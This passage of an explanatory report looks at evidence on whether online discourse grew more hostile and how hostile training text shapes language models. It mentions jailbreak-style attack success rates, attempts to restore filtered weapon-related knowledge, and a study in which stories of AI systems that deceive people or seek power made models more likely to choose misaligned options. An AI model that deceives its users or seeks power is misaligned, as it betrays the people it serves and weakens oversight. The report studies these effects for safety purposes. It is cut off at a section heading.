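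Alexander also objects to how the researchers measured change. The share of Americans who say that most people can be trusted fell from about 45% to 30% over roughly 50 years, yet Mastroianni and Gilbert classed the change as negligible because the year explained only 0.8% of the variation. In a comment on his newsletter, Experimental History, Mastroianni told a reader that the early trust surveys were very noisy and that any real decline was "maybe a few percentage points at most".

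The 0.8% figure supports Alexander here. If the surveys were spread evenly over the period, a steady fall from 45% to 30% would give almost exactly 0.8%, whereas a fall of four points would give less than 0.1%. The percentage is tiny even for a large fall because people surveyed in the same year disagree so much. Similarly, if the toxic share of comments rose from 5% to 8%, toxic comments would become 60% more common, but the year would explain only about 0.1% of the variation between comments.

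Another objection concerns the meaning of "morality". Alexander suggests that people judge the present by the standards they grew up with, which may include chastity, religion or hard work. People in each generation could then be right that the world has moved away from their standards. Mastroianni answers in Experimental History that the research covers only the parts of morality that nearly everyone agrees on. When pollsters ask for examples of moral decline, people most often mention disrespect and dishonest leaders. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 283*, Alexander accepts that people today think kindness and honesty have declined, but argues that the meaning of "kind" can change too. The questions about specific behaviour partly avoid this problem, since "letting a stranger go ahead in line" probably means much the same as it did 20 years ago.

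Complaints about moral decline may not be as constant as they seem. Just the Social Facts' *Bad to worse?* (2026) notes that the 177 survey questions include more than 70 different wordings, which the main analysis treats alike. If pollsters gradually switched to wordings that attract fewer complaints, the changing mix of questions could hide a growing belief in decline. Answers to one frequently repeated question, about satisfaction with the country's moral direction, became clearly more negative, while answers to another, about whether moral values were getting better or worse, showed no clear trend. If complaints have grown over time, they may be partly a response to real events.

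### Memories of other people's childhoods

Adults have complained about the young for at least 2,600 years. In *Kids these days*, Protzko and Schooler (2019) asked American adults to compare today's children with those of their own childhood on several traits, and measured the same traits in the adults.

| Trait | Participants | Average belief about today's children | Who saw the most decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
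| Respect for elders | 1,824 | Less respectful | More authoritarian people |
| Intelligence | 134 | No change | People with larger vocabularies |
| Enjoyment of reading | 1,500 | Enjoy it less | Better-read people |

The links in the last column were modest. For example, people one standard deviation better read rated today's children about 0.23 standard deviations lower on enjoyment of reading. The links were also specific to each trait. Authoritarian people were no more likely than others to think that children were becoming less intelligent, so the results don't just reflect general pessimism about society.

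Protzko and Schooler argue that people fill gaps in their memory of the past with what they are like now. Someone who loves reading today assumes that they and their friends loved it as children, so today's children seem to fall short. To test this, the researchers gave another 1,500 adults a reading test and told them at random that they had scored in the top or bottom 15%. Those told they had done badly remembered enjoying reading less as children and, because of that, saw slightly less decline in children today.

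This is good evidence that present beliefs can alter memories of the past, because the feedback was randomly assigned. But the effect was very small, and the feedback did not change people's memories of how much their childhood friends enjoyed reading. The memory bias can therefore explain only part of the belief in decline.

*Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* later found the reverse pattern for bad traits such as narcissism. People with more of a bad trait saw less decline in the young, perhaps because they assumed that children had always been that way. If memories of online life work similarly, people who have become more polite with age may remember the forums of their youth as more polite than they were, though none of these studies tested that.

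### What nostalgia can't tell us

Nostalgia makes testimony about the past less informative. Suppose 85% of people would say the internet had become nastier if it had, and 75% would say so if it hadn't. Someone who thought a decline 50% likely should raise that estimate only to 53% after hearing a randomly chosen person say the internet had become nastier (0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.75)).

People's nostalgia should not push the estimated probability of a decline below 50%. It removes one reason to believe in a decline, but it isn't evidence that the tone stayed the same. Protzko and Schooler acknowledge that they can't rule out real declines in some traits. Press reports that the internet has always been this bad also need evidence from the text itself, rather than from the fact that people always complain.

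People don't complain about everything, either. In the surveys that Mastroianni and Gilbert collected, 59% of Americans said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and half said the same about gay people. Most respondents in the survey on AI text agreed with every complaint, but that survey listed only complaints.

Finally, evidence about how people treat one another in everyday life can't settle whether they became less kind online, because behaviour can worsen in one setting without worsening in others. Members of Congress, for example, became ruder on Twitter while incivility in their floor speeches stayed flat or fell.

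### How many people post abuse?

People also overestimate how many users post toxic comments today. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) asked Americans what share of active Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment during an 18-month period. Across three studies with 1,090 participants, the average guess was just over 40%. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* put the share at 3.1%.

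The size of the error depends on the cut-off for "severely toxic". Lee and colleagues recalculated the true figure with looser ones:

| Cut-off score | Accounts with at least one such comment | Average guess too high by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.1% | 38 points |
| 0.8 | 13.9% | 28 points |
| 0.7 | 20.6% | 21 points |
| 0.6 | 29.4% | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 33.1% | 8 points |

The strictest cut-off misses many toxic comments, so 3.1% is too low, but the looser ones include many false alarms. When the original researchers checked comments from accounts that had never scored above 0.9, only 19% to 29% of those flagged at the looser cut-offs were toxic. People therefore seem to overestimate, but probably by much less than the thirteenfold that the strictest cut-off implies.

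The overestimates don't seem to come from misunderstanding what counts as toxic. In the second study, 185 participants sorted 20 Reddit comments into toxic and non-toxic, and mostly agreed with the classifier. All but eight still overestimated the share of toxic accounts. But half of the comments were toxic, which may have encouraged high guesses.

A likelier reason is that people notice comments without keeping track of who wrote them. The 3.1% of accounts wrote 33% of all Reddit comments, most of them harmless. Participants in the first study estimated this share of comments at 38% on average. They seem to have a fair idea of how much these accounts write, but think that far more people are responsible.

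"Occasional" abusers, rather than a handful of dedicated trolls, wrote most of the abuse. They made up 71% of the toxic accounts and wrote 71% of the toxic comments, about 15 each over 18 months. The most abusive group made up only 4.3% of the toxic accounts.

People overestimate the size of many small groups, so they might have made the same mistake about internet users 20 years ago. If the error never changed, it would make the internet seem too hostile in every year, but it wouldn't make the internet seem to get worse. It may still contribute to the belief in a decline, though. In the third study, Lee and colleagues told a randomly chosen half of 611 participants the true figures, while the others read about Reddit's history. Those who learned the figures felt better and saw somewhat less moral decline in the United States, but they were no less cynical and no more trusting of people in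 general. Some may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because the text had told them that most people never post toxic content.

### What readers see

Even rare abuse is hard to avoid. Only about 0.8% of the Reddit comments were toxic, but 55% of accounts had commented in a thread that contained one. At that rate, someone who reads 100 random comments has a 55% chance of seeing at least one toxic comment. If they used to read 100 comments a week and now read 1,000, they will see about eight toxic comments a week instead of one, even though the toxic share hasn't changed.

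Reach can therefore make something seem more common than it is. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Public Discourse Gets Wrong About Social Media Misinformation* gives an extreme example. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached up to 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but those posts made up only about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their feeds.

Many platforms also use engagement ranking, which favours posts that people are likely to click on, share or reply to. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter's ranked feed with one that showed the newest tweets first. Political tweets in the ranked feed expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the other side. Users also rated these tweets as less worthwhile.

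In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) tested ranking on a much larger scale, on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. About 2 million users received randomly chosen posts for a month, while 6 million kept their personalised feeds. Kalra counted a post as toxic if it was political and Perspective rated it as abusive, a measure meant to capture attacks on India's Muslim minority.

Users with personalised feeds saw an average of 19 toxic posts among 247. Users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts, but they also saw 14% fewer posts overall, so the toxic share fell only from about 7.7% to 6.5%. Compared with random selection, personalised ranking showed some users more toxic posts and others fewer. Among users who had previously seen the most toxic posts, random selection roughly halved the number, from 38 to 19. Among those who had seen the fewest, it raised the number from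 10 to 13.

Ranking can also distort people's idea of what others think. *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) summarises an argument by Oswald and colleagues that readers mistake a small, outspoken minority for the public. They suggest showing how many people viewed a post as well as how many shared it, so that silent readers become visible.

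#### Counting posts or counting views

The toxic share of posts counts each post once. The toxic share of views counts each post every time someone sees it:

**Toxic share of views = views of toxic posts ÷ views of all posts**

Suppose a site publishes 1,000 posts every year, 50 of them toxic. At first, every post gets 100 views. The site then introduces a ranking system that triples the views of toxic posts and leaves the others unchanged.

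| | Before ranking | After ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Toxic share of posts | 5% | 5% |
| Views of toxic posts | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Views of other posts | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| Toxic share of views | 5% | 13.6% |

A reader can be right that they see more hostility on a site even when a researcher with a complete archive of its posts correctly finds no change in what people write. Readers could also see less hostility while people wrote more of it, if the site hid toxic posts from most users.

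Something like the first case may have happened on Twitter, where rude tweets by members of Congress had a growing advantage in retweets between 2009 and 2019.

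## Does hostile training text make a hostile model?

Hostile text in pretraining usually makes a model write more hostile text, at least until developers train it further. But removing that text can leave the model worse at recognising hostility. In one experiment, including a modest amount of hostile text made a small model easier to correct. The largest models in the main experiments had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and today's leading models are probably far larger.

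People's impressions of the internet depend on which posts they see, but in training, an angry post that a million people saw counts the same as one that nobody saw, unless developers remove, repeat or reweight either.

### How tone could reach a model's behaviour

During pretraining, a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a document, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token more likely. A model trained on many quarrels therefore gives insults a higher probability than a model trained on few. But it also learns where insults tend to occur. For example, they follow "You clearly didn't read the article" more often than they follow the first line of a recipe.

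A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a corpus contains only hostile and civil documents, and an ideal model continues any prompt in the manner of the documents where such prompts occur:

**Chance of a hostile continuation = (h × r) ÷ (h × r + 1 − h)**

Here, h is the hostile share of the corpus, and r is how many times more common the prompt is in hostile documents than in civil ones.

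| Prompt | 5% of corpus hostile | 2.5% of corpus hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common in both (r = 1) | 5% | 2.5% |
| Somewhat typical of hostile text (r = 10) | 34% | 20% |
| Very typical of hostile text (r = 1,000) | 98% | 96% |

Halving the amount of hostile training text halves the risk of a hostile reply after a neutral prompt but barely changes it after an openly hostile one. Real documents don't divide neatly into hostile and non-hostile, but filtering out hostile text should help least when the user is already being hostile.

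Few people use a base model, which is a model that has only been pretrained. Developers first train it further, which is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on examples of good replies. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they use pairs of replies to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. They can also add instructions to the prompt, or "steer" the model by altering its internal activity as it writes.

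Post-training can make a model polite without removing its ability to be rude. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) cites research which found that post-training bypasses the mechanism for producing toxic text but leaves it in place. This may be why models asked to imitate social media users often wrote ruder replies than the users did.

### Filtering out toxic text

The best-known experiment on filtering comes from Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of two public corpora, C4 (a cleaned copy of a 2019 web crawl) and the Pile (a mixture of 22 sources). For the toxicity tests, they scored documents with Perspective and removed those above a threshold.

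The researchers measured toxic output by giving each base model the openings of passages and generating 25 continuations of each opening. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model on texts that people had labelled, then tested whether it could tell toxic texts from harmless ones. A recognition score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. The table shows the results for C4, with recognition averaged over four test sets.

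| Documents removed | Harmless openings with a toxic continuation | Toxic openings with a toxic continuation | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9 |
| Most toxic 2.3% | 41.9% | 84.3% | 88.3 |
| Most toxic 14.2% | 34.8% | 71.3% | 87.5 |
| Most toxic 39.2% | 19.8% | 55.0% | 84.3 |
| Least toxic 7.8% | 49.6% | 87.8% | 90.1 |

The strictest filter cut the figure for harmless openings by about half and the figure for toxic openings by about a third, which fits the calculation above. The percentages are high because an opening counted if even one of its 25 continuations was toxic. If every harmless opening carried the same risk, 41.8% would mean that about 2% of individual continuations were toxic, and 19.8% would mean about 1%.

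Recognition worsened most on texts designed to be hard to classify. On the hardest test set, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 under the strictest filter, even though the model had been fine-tuned for that task. The milder filters may have done little or no harm. Longpre and colleagues report two sets of scores for the unfiltered C4 model that differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test set, so small drops could be noise.

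The strictest filter also lowered scores on question-answering tests by 2.7% on average, possibly because it removed so much text rather than because that text was toxic. But when the researchers removed the least toxic documents instead, question answering improved by 1.7%. Recognition also improved, while toxic output rose.

The choice of sources also affected toxic output. Removing books from the Pile cut toxic output by about 6%, and removing Wikipedia raised it by about 4%. Books scored as the most toxic source and had the most profanity and sexual content, although they also scored well on quality. Removing the "social" category, which included chat logs, emails and subtitles, made almost no difference, but that category was only about 1% of the Pile. A developer who worries only about forums may therefore overlook books, a larger source of toxic text.

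The experiment used Perspective both to choose which documents to remove and to score the models' output. It therefore shows only that models trained on filtered data wrote less text that Perspective flags, including text it flags by mistake. They may have written calmly worded prejudice as often as models trained on unfiltered data. The output tests also used base models, so they don't show how polite an assistant would be after post-training.

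### Adding hostile text on purpose

Li and colleagues tried the opposite. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a mix of C4 text and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. They kept the C4 text at about 20 billion tokens and raised 4chan's share of the mix from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mix to reduce the influence of chance.

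Adding 4chan posts generally made the base models more toxic. But after several kinds of correction, the models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than those trained on none. The corrected models were least toxic when about 10% of their training text came from 4chan. The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts: ToxiGen, which concerns minorities and other groups, and RealToxicityPrompts, which contains unfinished passages likely to draw out toxic text.

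| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

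#### Why might hostile text help?

Li and colleagues think that a model needs enough examples of toxicity to represent it separately from other things. Researchers often picture a concept inside a model as a direction in a space with many dimensions. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement:

**Entanglement of a concept = the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other concept's direction**

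The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Steering pushes the model's activity away from the toxic direction. If that direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the one for informal speech, a push of one unit also moves the activity 0.8 units along the informal direction. With an overlap of 0.3, this side effect is only 0.3 units.

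In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became much less entangled with the others as the researchers added examples of it. The evidence from the 1-billion-parameter models is less direct. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of individual parts of each model. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained without it, and more of them were highly accurate. That helps with steering, which adjusts only the most informative parts, but it doesn't prove that the features' directions overlap less.

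#### How strong is the evidence?

Steering also makes the models worse at predicting ordinary web text, which the toxicity scores don't measure. Li and colleagues found that strong steering raised the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts this text, to 3.23 in the 10% 4chan model but only to 2.88 in the clean one. It is fairer to compare the models at similar losses, using medium steering for the 4chan model (loss 2.85) and strong steering for the clean one. The 4chan model was then much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but no better on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

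The result for DPO is more persuasive because toxicity fell on both sets of prompts, while the loss was almost the same with and without 4chan (2.73 and 2.71). Developers also use DPO widely. For supervised fine-tuning, the benefit was small.

Whether the hostility itself helped is less clear. 4chan posts are also informal, short and conversational, and the models trained on them saw more text overall. Li and colleagues don't describe a comparison with an equal amount of civil forum discussion, which might have had some of the same effect.

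They also tested the models with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. With strong steering, these attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Without steering, they succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models.

The results suggest that a corpus with almost no hostile text could make post-training less effective, at least in a small model. They don't mean that developers should add 4chan posts to their training text.

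### Deleting hostile sentences or rewriting them

A developer could also rewrite hostile text and keep its information. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) compared rewriting with deletion in compact models similar to BERT, an older language model with about 110 million parameters in its standard version. Each model learned from only 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old may have encountered. The corpus included stories, subtitles and speech to children, yet classifiers labelled 3.39% of its sentences as toxic or hateful.

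The researchers trained models on four versions of the corpus:

| Version | Bias | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Baseline | Baseline |
| Hostile sentences rewritten | Slightly lower | Slightly better |
| Hostile sentences deleted | Much lower | Slightly worse |
| Same number of harmless sentences deleted | Fell less than when hostile sentences were deleted | Slightly worse |

The last version is a control, because shrinking a corpus could itself change a model's biases. Deleting harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but didn't reduce bias as much, so the hostile content itself seems to have mattered.

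The researchers used Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model, to rewrite the text, and told it to keep the meaning of each sentence. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the model may have introduced its own biases. It may also have preserved those in the original text, since polite wording can still express a stereotype.

"Bias" here means a preference for stereotypes. The tests record how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical statement than to one that contradicts the stereotype, which an unbiased model would do half the time. They didn't measure whether the models would insult anyone. The researchers repeated a separate experiment on gender balance with different random starting points, but they don't describe doing so for the hostile sentences. They also say that promising results from such small models need to be checked on larger ones.

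The corpus comes from BabyLM, an annual competition to train models on a small amount of text, and was meant to resemble a child's experience. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on the corpus could nonetheless produce toxic text and hate speech. The organisers have since released a detoxified version based on the work of Trhlik and colleagues.

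### Knowledge and tendency

A model's ability to recognise hostility is different from its tendency to produce it. A model might identify abuse reliably but rarely write it, as a human moderator can, or it might write abuse often and identify it badly. Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter reduced both the ability and the tendency, while Li and colleagues tried to increase the ability and then suppress the tendency.

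O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering training data has more lasting effects on knowledge than on tendencies. They removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining text. Next, they tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards added in post-training usually failed within a few hundred. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if the prompt contained it.

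Filtering out toxic and harmful text did not give the same protection to models from earlier work by Maini and colleagues (2025). O'Brien and colleagues found that these models were not consistently harder to corrupt through further training than models trained on unfiltered text, and that a series of bad examples in the prompt could still get them to misbehave.

The proposed explanation is that dangerous scientific knowledge consists of precise facts found in few documents, so if a developer removes those documents, the model has little to rebuild the facts from. Toxicity doesn't depend on rare facts, because any model that can write about stupidity and address a reader as "you" can already do nearly everything required to write an insult.

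O'Brien and colleagues present this as speculation. None of these studies filtered both kinds of text from the same corpus and then attacked the resulting models in the same way. The models being compared differ in size, training text and filters, any of which could explain the difference in results.

The argument is consistent with Longpre and colleagues' finding that filtering roughly halved toxic output after harmless openings, because a filter can weaken a tendency in the base model without making it hard to restore through later training. In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark designed to handle models of up to about 8 billion parameters, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) report that adding fewer than 100 unsafe examples to 10,000 harmless conversations during fine-tuning was enough to increase unsafe behaviour.

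### When should a model learn about harm?

Developers could also keep harmful material out at first and introduce it later with an explanation of what is wrong with it. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested this with models of 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 600 billion tokens. Their training text included three kinds of safety material:

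- Harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger
- Harmful requests paired with refusals
- Harmful passages containing a special marker that labels them as unsafe

Some models trained on this material from the start. Others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining before training on this material too. A final group trained only on safe text throughout.

With ordinary text generation, the base models that first received the material 20% or 60% of the way through training were the safest, and those trained only on safe text were the least safe. After fine-tuning on school maths problems, which can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, introducing the material about 20% of the way through training worked best.

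The best time to introduce the marker was different for SafeBeam, which generates several possible continuations at once and discards those that seem likely to lead to the unsafe marker. SafeBeam generally worked best when the model had seen the marker from the start of training, probably because the model had more time to associate it with harmful text. But against prompts optimised to break the model's safeguards, it worked better when the model first saw the marker after 20% or 60% of training.

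The models trained only on safe text did poorly, which fits the idea that a model has to know about harm to avoid it. But their training also lacked the explanations and the examples of refusal. The experiment therefore shows that explicit lessons about harm can be more effective than filtering alone, but not that raw hostile text would have helped.

Sam and colleagues mostly measured whether the models complied with harmful requests, which is different from rudeness, since a model could politely explain how to pick a lock. The models that started later also saw less of the safety material, so timing and quantity changed together. However, the models that saw the most material were not always the safest.

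*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also suggests that text near the end of pretraining has a large influence. The researchers trained models on either safety material or ordinary web text for the last 500 million tokens, then gave them the same post-training. On one set of unsafe requests, the score for loss of refusals was 35.7 with the safety material and 51.2 with web text. A single pass through 219 million tokens of the safety material worked about as well, so repetition doesn't explain the result.

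If this also applies to tone, the text developers save for the final stage could matter more than the average tone of the web.

### Stories about badly behaved AI

A model may also pick up behaviour from what the text describes, whatever its tone. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seek power make a model more likely to choose such actions. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them scenarios with two options, one of which was "misaligned", meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users wanted.

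| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added stories made up only about 1% of the training text. The researchers wrote them around the main questions, so some improvement on those questions is unsurprising. But the good examples worked just as well on the separate questions, which had no matching stories, while the bad examples had no effect on them.

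Post-training narrowed the differences but did not remove them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model given bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the same process that made Li and colleagues' models easier to correct after training on 4chan text.

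The experiment concerns content rather than tone, so a cheerful story about an AI that tricks its owner would count as a bad example. Still, adding examples of AIs behaving well had a much larger effect than removing examples of AIs behaving badly, and it may be worth testing whether the same is true of tone.

### Gloom, sarcasm and warmth

Toxicity has received far more attention than milder qualities, partly because it causes obvious problems for companies and Perspective made it easy to measure. Yet two of the clearest long-run changes in this report are that headlines have become more negative and new websites more cheerful. None of the experiments above varied gloom, sarcasm or warmth while keeping the text's subject the same.

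*Experiences Build Characters* (2026) comes closest to answering this question. The researchers continued pretraining a model on different kinds of text, such as legal and mathematical writing, and then measured its "personality". They also examined a 200,000-token sample of the training text for features such as sentiment and emotional detachment. The version trained on scientific and mathematical writing scored relatively high on agreeableness. They attribute this to phrases like "we denote", which present reasoning as something people do together.

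That explanation is plausible but hard to test with these data. Mathematical and legal texts differ in subject, vocabulary and sentence structure as well as warmth, and the researchers looked for explanations after they saw the personality scores. A model's answers to a personality test also may not predict how it treats users.

Later adjustments can change a model's emotional tone. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) includes examples of steering a model towards happiness. Without steering, the model responded to a message with "I'm sorry to hear that" and an offer of help. With steering, it responded with claims of happiness and talk of being a "forever friend". The steered reply would score higher on a measure of positive sentiment, but it was much less kind, since the message called for sympathy.

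These examples show that developers can redirect a model's tone after pretraining, but not whether a gloomier corpus would have made the pretrained model gloomier.

### How far do the results extend to larger models?

| Experiment | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Trhlik and colleagues | Compact, BERT-like | 100 million words |
| Li and colleagues | 1 billion | 20–26 billion tokens |
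| Longpre and colleagues | 1.5 billion | About 185 billion tokens |
| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 600 billion tokens |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion tokens |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | About 550 billion tokens |

For comparison, Trhlik and colleagues note that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. That is 27 times as much text as the largest of the models above was trained on, and roughly 700 times as much as Li and colleagues used in their smallest mixture.

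Toxic text probably raises toxic output in larger base models too, since this follows from how pretraining works, but specific numbers, such as the best share of 4chan text, will probably differ. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% hostile text would be 15 billion tokens, about seven times as much as in Li and colleagues' 10% mixture. If the amount matters more than the share, a large model could learn to recognise hostility well even from a heavily filtered corpus. A larger model also has more room to represent concepts separately, which could reduce any benefit from adding hostile text.

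Large models may also be better at keeping hostile language to the contexts where it belongs. And developers of leading models do much more post-training than these researchers did, which may hide more of the effect of pretraining. None of the experiments measured how the effect of tone changes with model size.

Even in the small models, modestly changing the amount of toxic text had little effect. Removing the most toxic 2.3% of C4 documents left toxic output unchanged on average, and removing 5.1% reduced it by about 9%. Many comments never reach a pretraining corpus, so a rise of a few percentage points in the toxicity of online discussions would probably make little difference to a model trained mostly on web pages.

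The text in such corpora may not have become more hostile. Longpre and colleagues compared versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and found that the later ones were slightly less toxic and more positive. This doesn't show that people became kinder, because each version also contains older pages and Common Crawl greatly expanded its coverage in 2017. Still, developers who switched to newer crawls were probably training on slightly milder text, during years when members of Congress and some online communities were becoming ruder.

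## Should training text be chosen or weighted by its date or its tone?

Developers can leave out some web text, or give a source more weight by training on it more often. They could give more weight to older text if it was kinder, or if they want to avoid AI writing.

Choosing or weighting training text by date would probably do little to make a model more polite, because the differences in tone between periods are small and uncertain, while the differences between sources are large. Avoiding AI writing is a better reason to use older text, but models trained on old text are worse at predicting new text. Developers could also filter text by tone, but filters often remove harmless text about minorities and miss politely worded prejudice.

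### The case for older text

Choosing text by date has some practical advantages. Web archives record when they saved each page, so a developer doesn't need a classifier that might misjudge the text. A date rule also doesn't single out a subject or a group of people, as a list of banned words can. Hostility also rose in some places, such as the tweets of members of Congress, so older text from those places is probably milder.

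For the plan to improve a model's manners, several things have to be true:

- Older text is milder than newer text of the same kind.
- The developer knows roughly when the text was written.
- The difference is large enough to change the training mixture noticeably.
- Better manners are worth the loss of recent language and knowledge.

The effects of toxic training data in small experimental models would also have to carry over to much larger ones.

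#### Was older text milder?

Older text was not consistently milder. In Avalle and colleagues' data, 9% of comments in Usenet's news groups were toxic, compared with 6% of comments on Facebook news pages from 2009 to 2016. A developer who replaced the Facebook comments with the Usenet ones would make the training data more toxic. Successive versions of the C4 web corpus became slightly milder between 2013 and 2022.

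Headlines are a better example of decline because they have become more negative since 2000. But negative text isn't necessarily hostile, and training a model on less of it would give the model less information about disasters and grief and might not make it more polite.

#### How reliable are the dates?

A web crawl records when a program saved a page, which may be long after someone wrote it. A page from a 2024 crawl could be a forum thread from 2004. The crawl date is only the latest date the text could have been written, so old crawls contain only old text, while recent crawls contain both old and new text.

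Dates in digital libraries can be too early or too late. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on books and other documents dated before the First World War, yet it contained information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to journals that the library had dated by their first volume, which let later volumes through the date filter.

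*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a similar problem in a collection of about 298,000 Polish documents meant to date from before 1918. Before cleaning, 331 of the documents contained the word "Hitler". The researchers also found 13 scans from lending collections that hold modern editions, and the archive's date field had not flagged any of them.

### How much would reweighting change?

Simple arithmetic shows how much a developer could gain by replacing some of the text in a mixture:

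**Change in toxic share = share of the mixture replaced × (toxic share of the new text − toxic share of the text it replaces)**

Suppose that 6% of old text and 8% of new text is toxic. A mixture with equal amounts of each is 7.0% toxic. If a developer doubles the weight of the old text, it makes up two thirds of the mixture, and the toxic share falls to (2 × 6% + 8%) ÷ 3, or 6.7%.

The table compares this with changes of source, using toxic shares that Avalle and colleagues measured:

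| Change to the mixture | Share replaced | Toxic share of replaced text → new text | Effect on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the weight of old text | 17% | 8% → 6% | −0.3 points |
| Use only old text | 50% | 8% → 6% | −1.0 points |
| Replace Voat news with Reddit news | 10% | 19% → 9% | −1.0 points |
| Replace Voat news with Reddit science | 10% | 19% → 1% | −1.8 points |

Replacing a tenth of the mixture can therefore have a larger effect than discarding all the new text. The last row is an extreme case, because few developers would take a tenth of their text from Voat, and a model has to be trained on news as well as science. Even the swap between two news forums, though, has as large an effect as using only old text.

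These figures treat all comments as equally long. If toxic comments are shorter, they make up less of the training text, and every effect in the table would be smaller. A reduction of 0.3 points would probably be undetectable in the finished model, given that removing the most toxic 2.3% of documents from C4 made no clear difference to toxic output.

### How web text changes with age

Weighting training text by date changes much more about the text than its tone. Thomas and colleagues grouped documents by crawl year and measured how web text changed over time in three pretraining corpora built from Common Crawl: FineWeb-Edu (2013 to 2025), Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024) and DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022).

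Over time, the typical document became longer and easier to compress, which usually means it was more repetitive. The mix of topics and the mix of parts of speech moved further from their 2013 values almost every year. So did the documents' average meaning, which the researchers measured by using a language model to represent each document as a list of numbers. Within a single corpus, this shift in meaning became as large as the 2013 gap between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC.

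Common Crawl's expansion in 2017 caused some of the drift, and AI writing may have caused some of the later drift. An AI detector's scores stayed flat until ChatGPT's release in late 2022, then rose sharply in the two corpora that cover later years. Four phrases associated with chatbots, including "delve" and "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern. But most of the other trends began long before 2022, so AI can't have started them.

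#### Models trained on a single year

To find out whether the drift matters, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model on each year of each corpus. Each model had 411 million parameters and was trained on about 8.2 billion tokens. The researchers then measured each model's loss (how badly it predicts text) on text from every year.

Some years' text may be harder to predict than others', so they compared each model with the one trained on the test year:

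**Excess loss = loss of the model trained on another year − loss of the model trained on the test year**

Suppose a model trained on 2015 text has a loss of 3.2 on 2022 text, and a model trained on 2022 text has a loss of 3.1 on the same text. The 2015 model's excess loss is 0.1.

In all three corpora, the excess loss grew steadily with the number of years between the training text and the text being predicted. It was also larger when a model trained on old text predicted new text than the other way round. One likely reason is that a 2022 crawl still contains many pages written in 2014.

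This counts against giving old text more weight. People always use a model after its developers have collected the training text, so the model has to handle text newer than what it was trained on, which is harder than handling older text.

#### Should developers discard old text instead?

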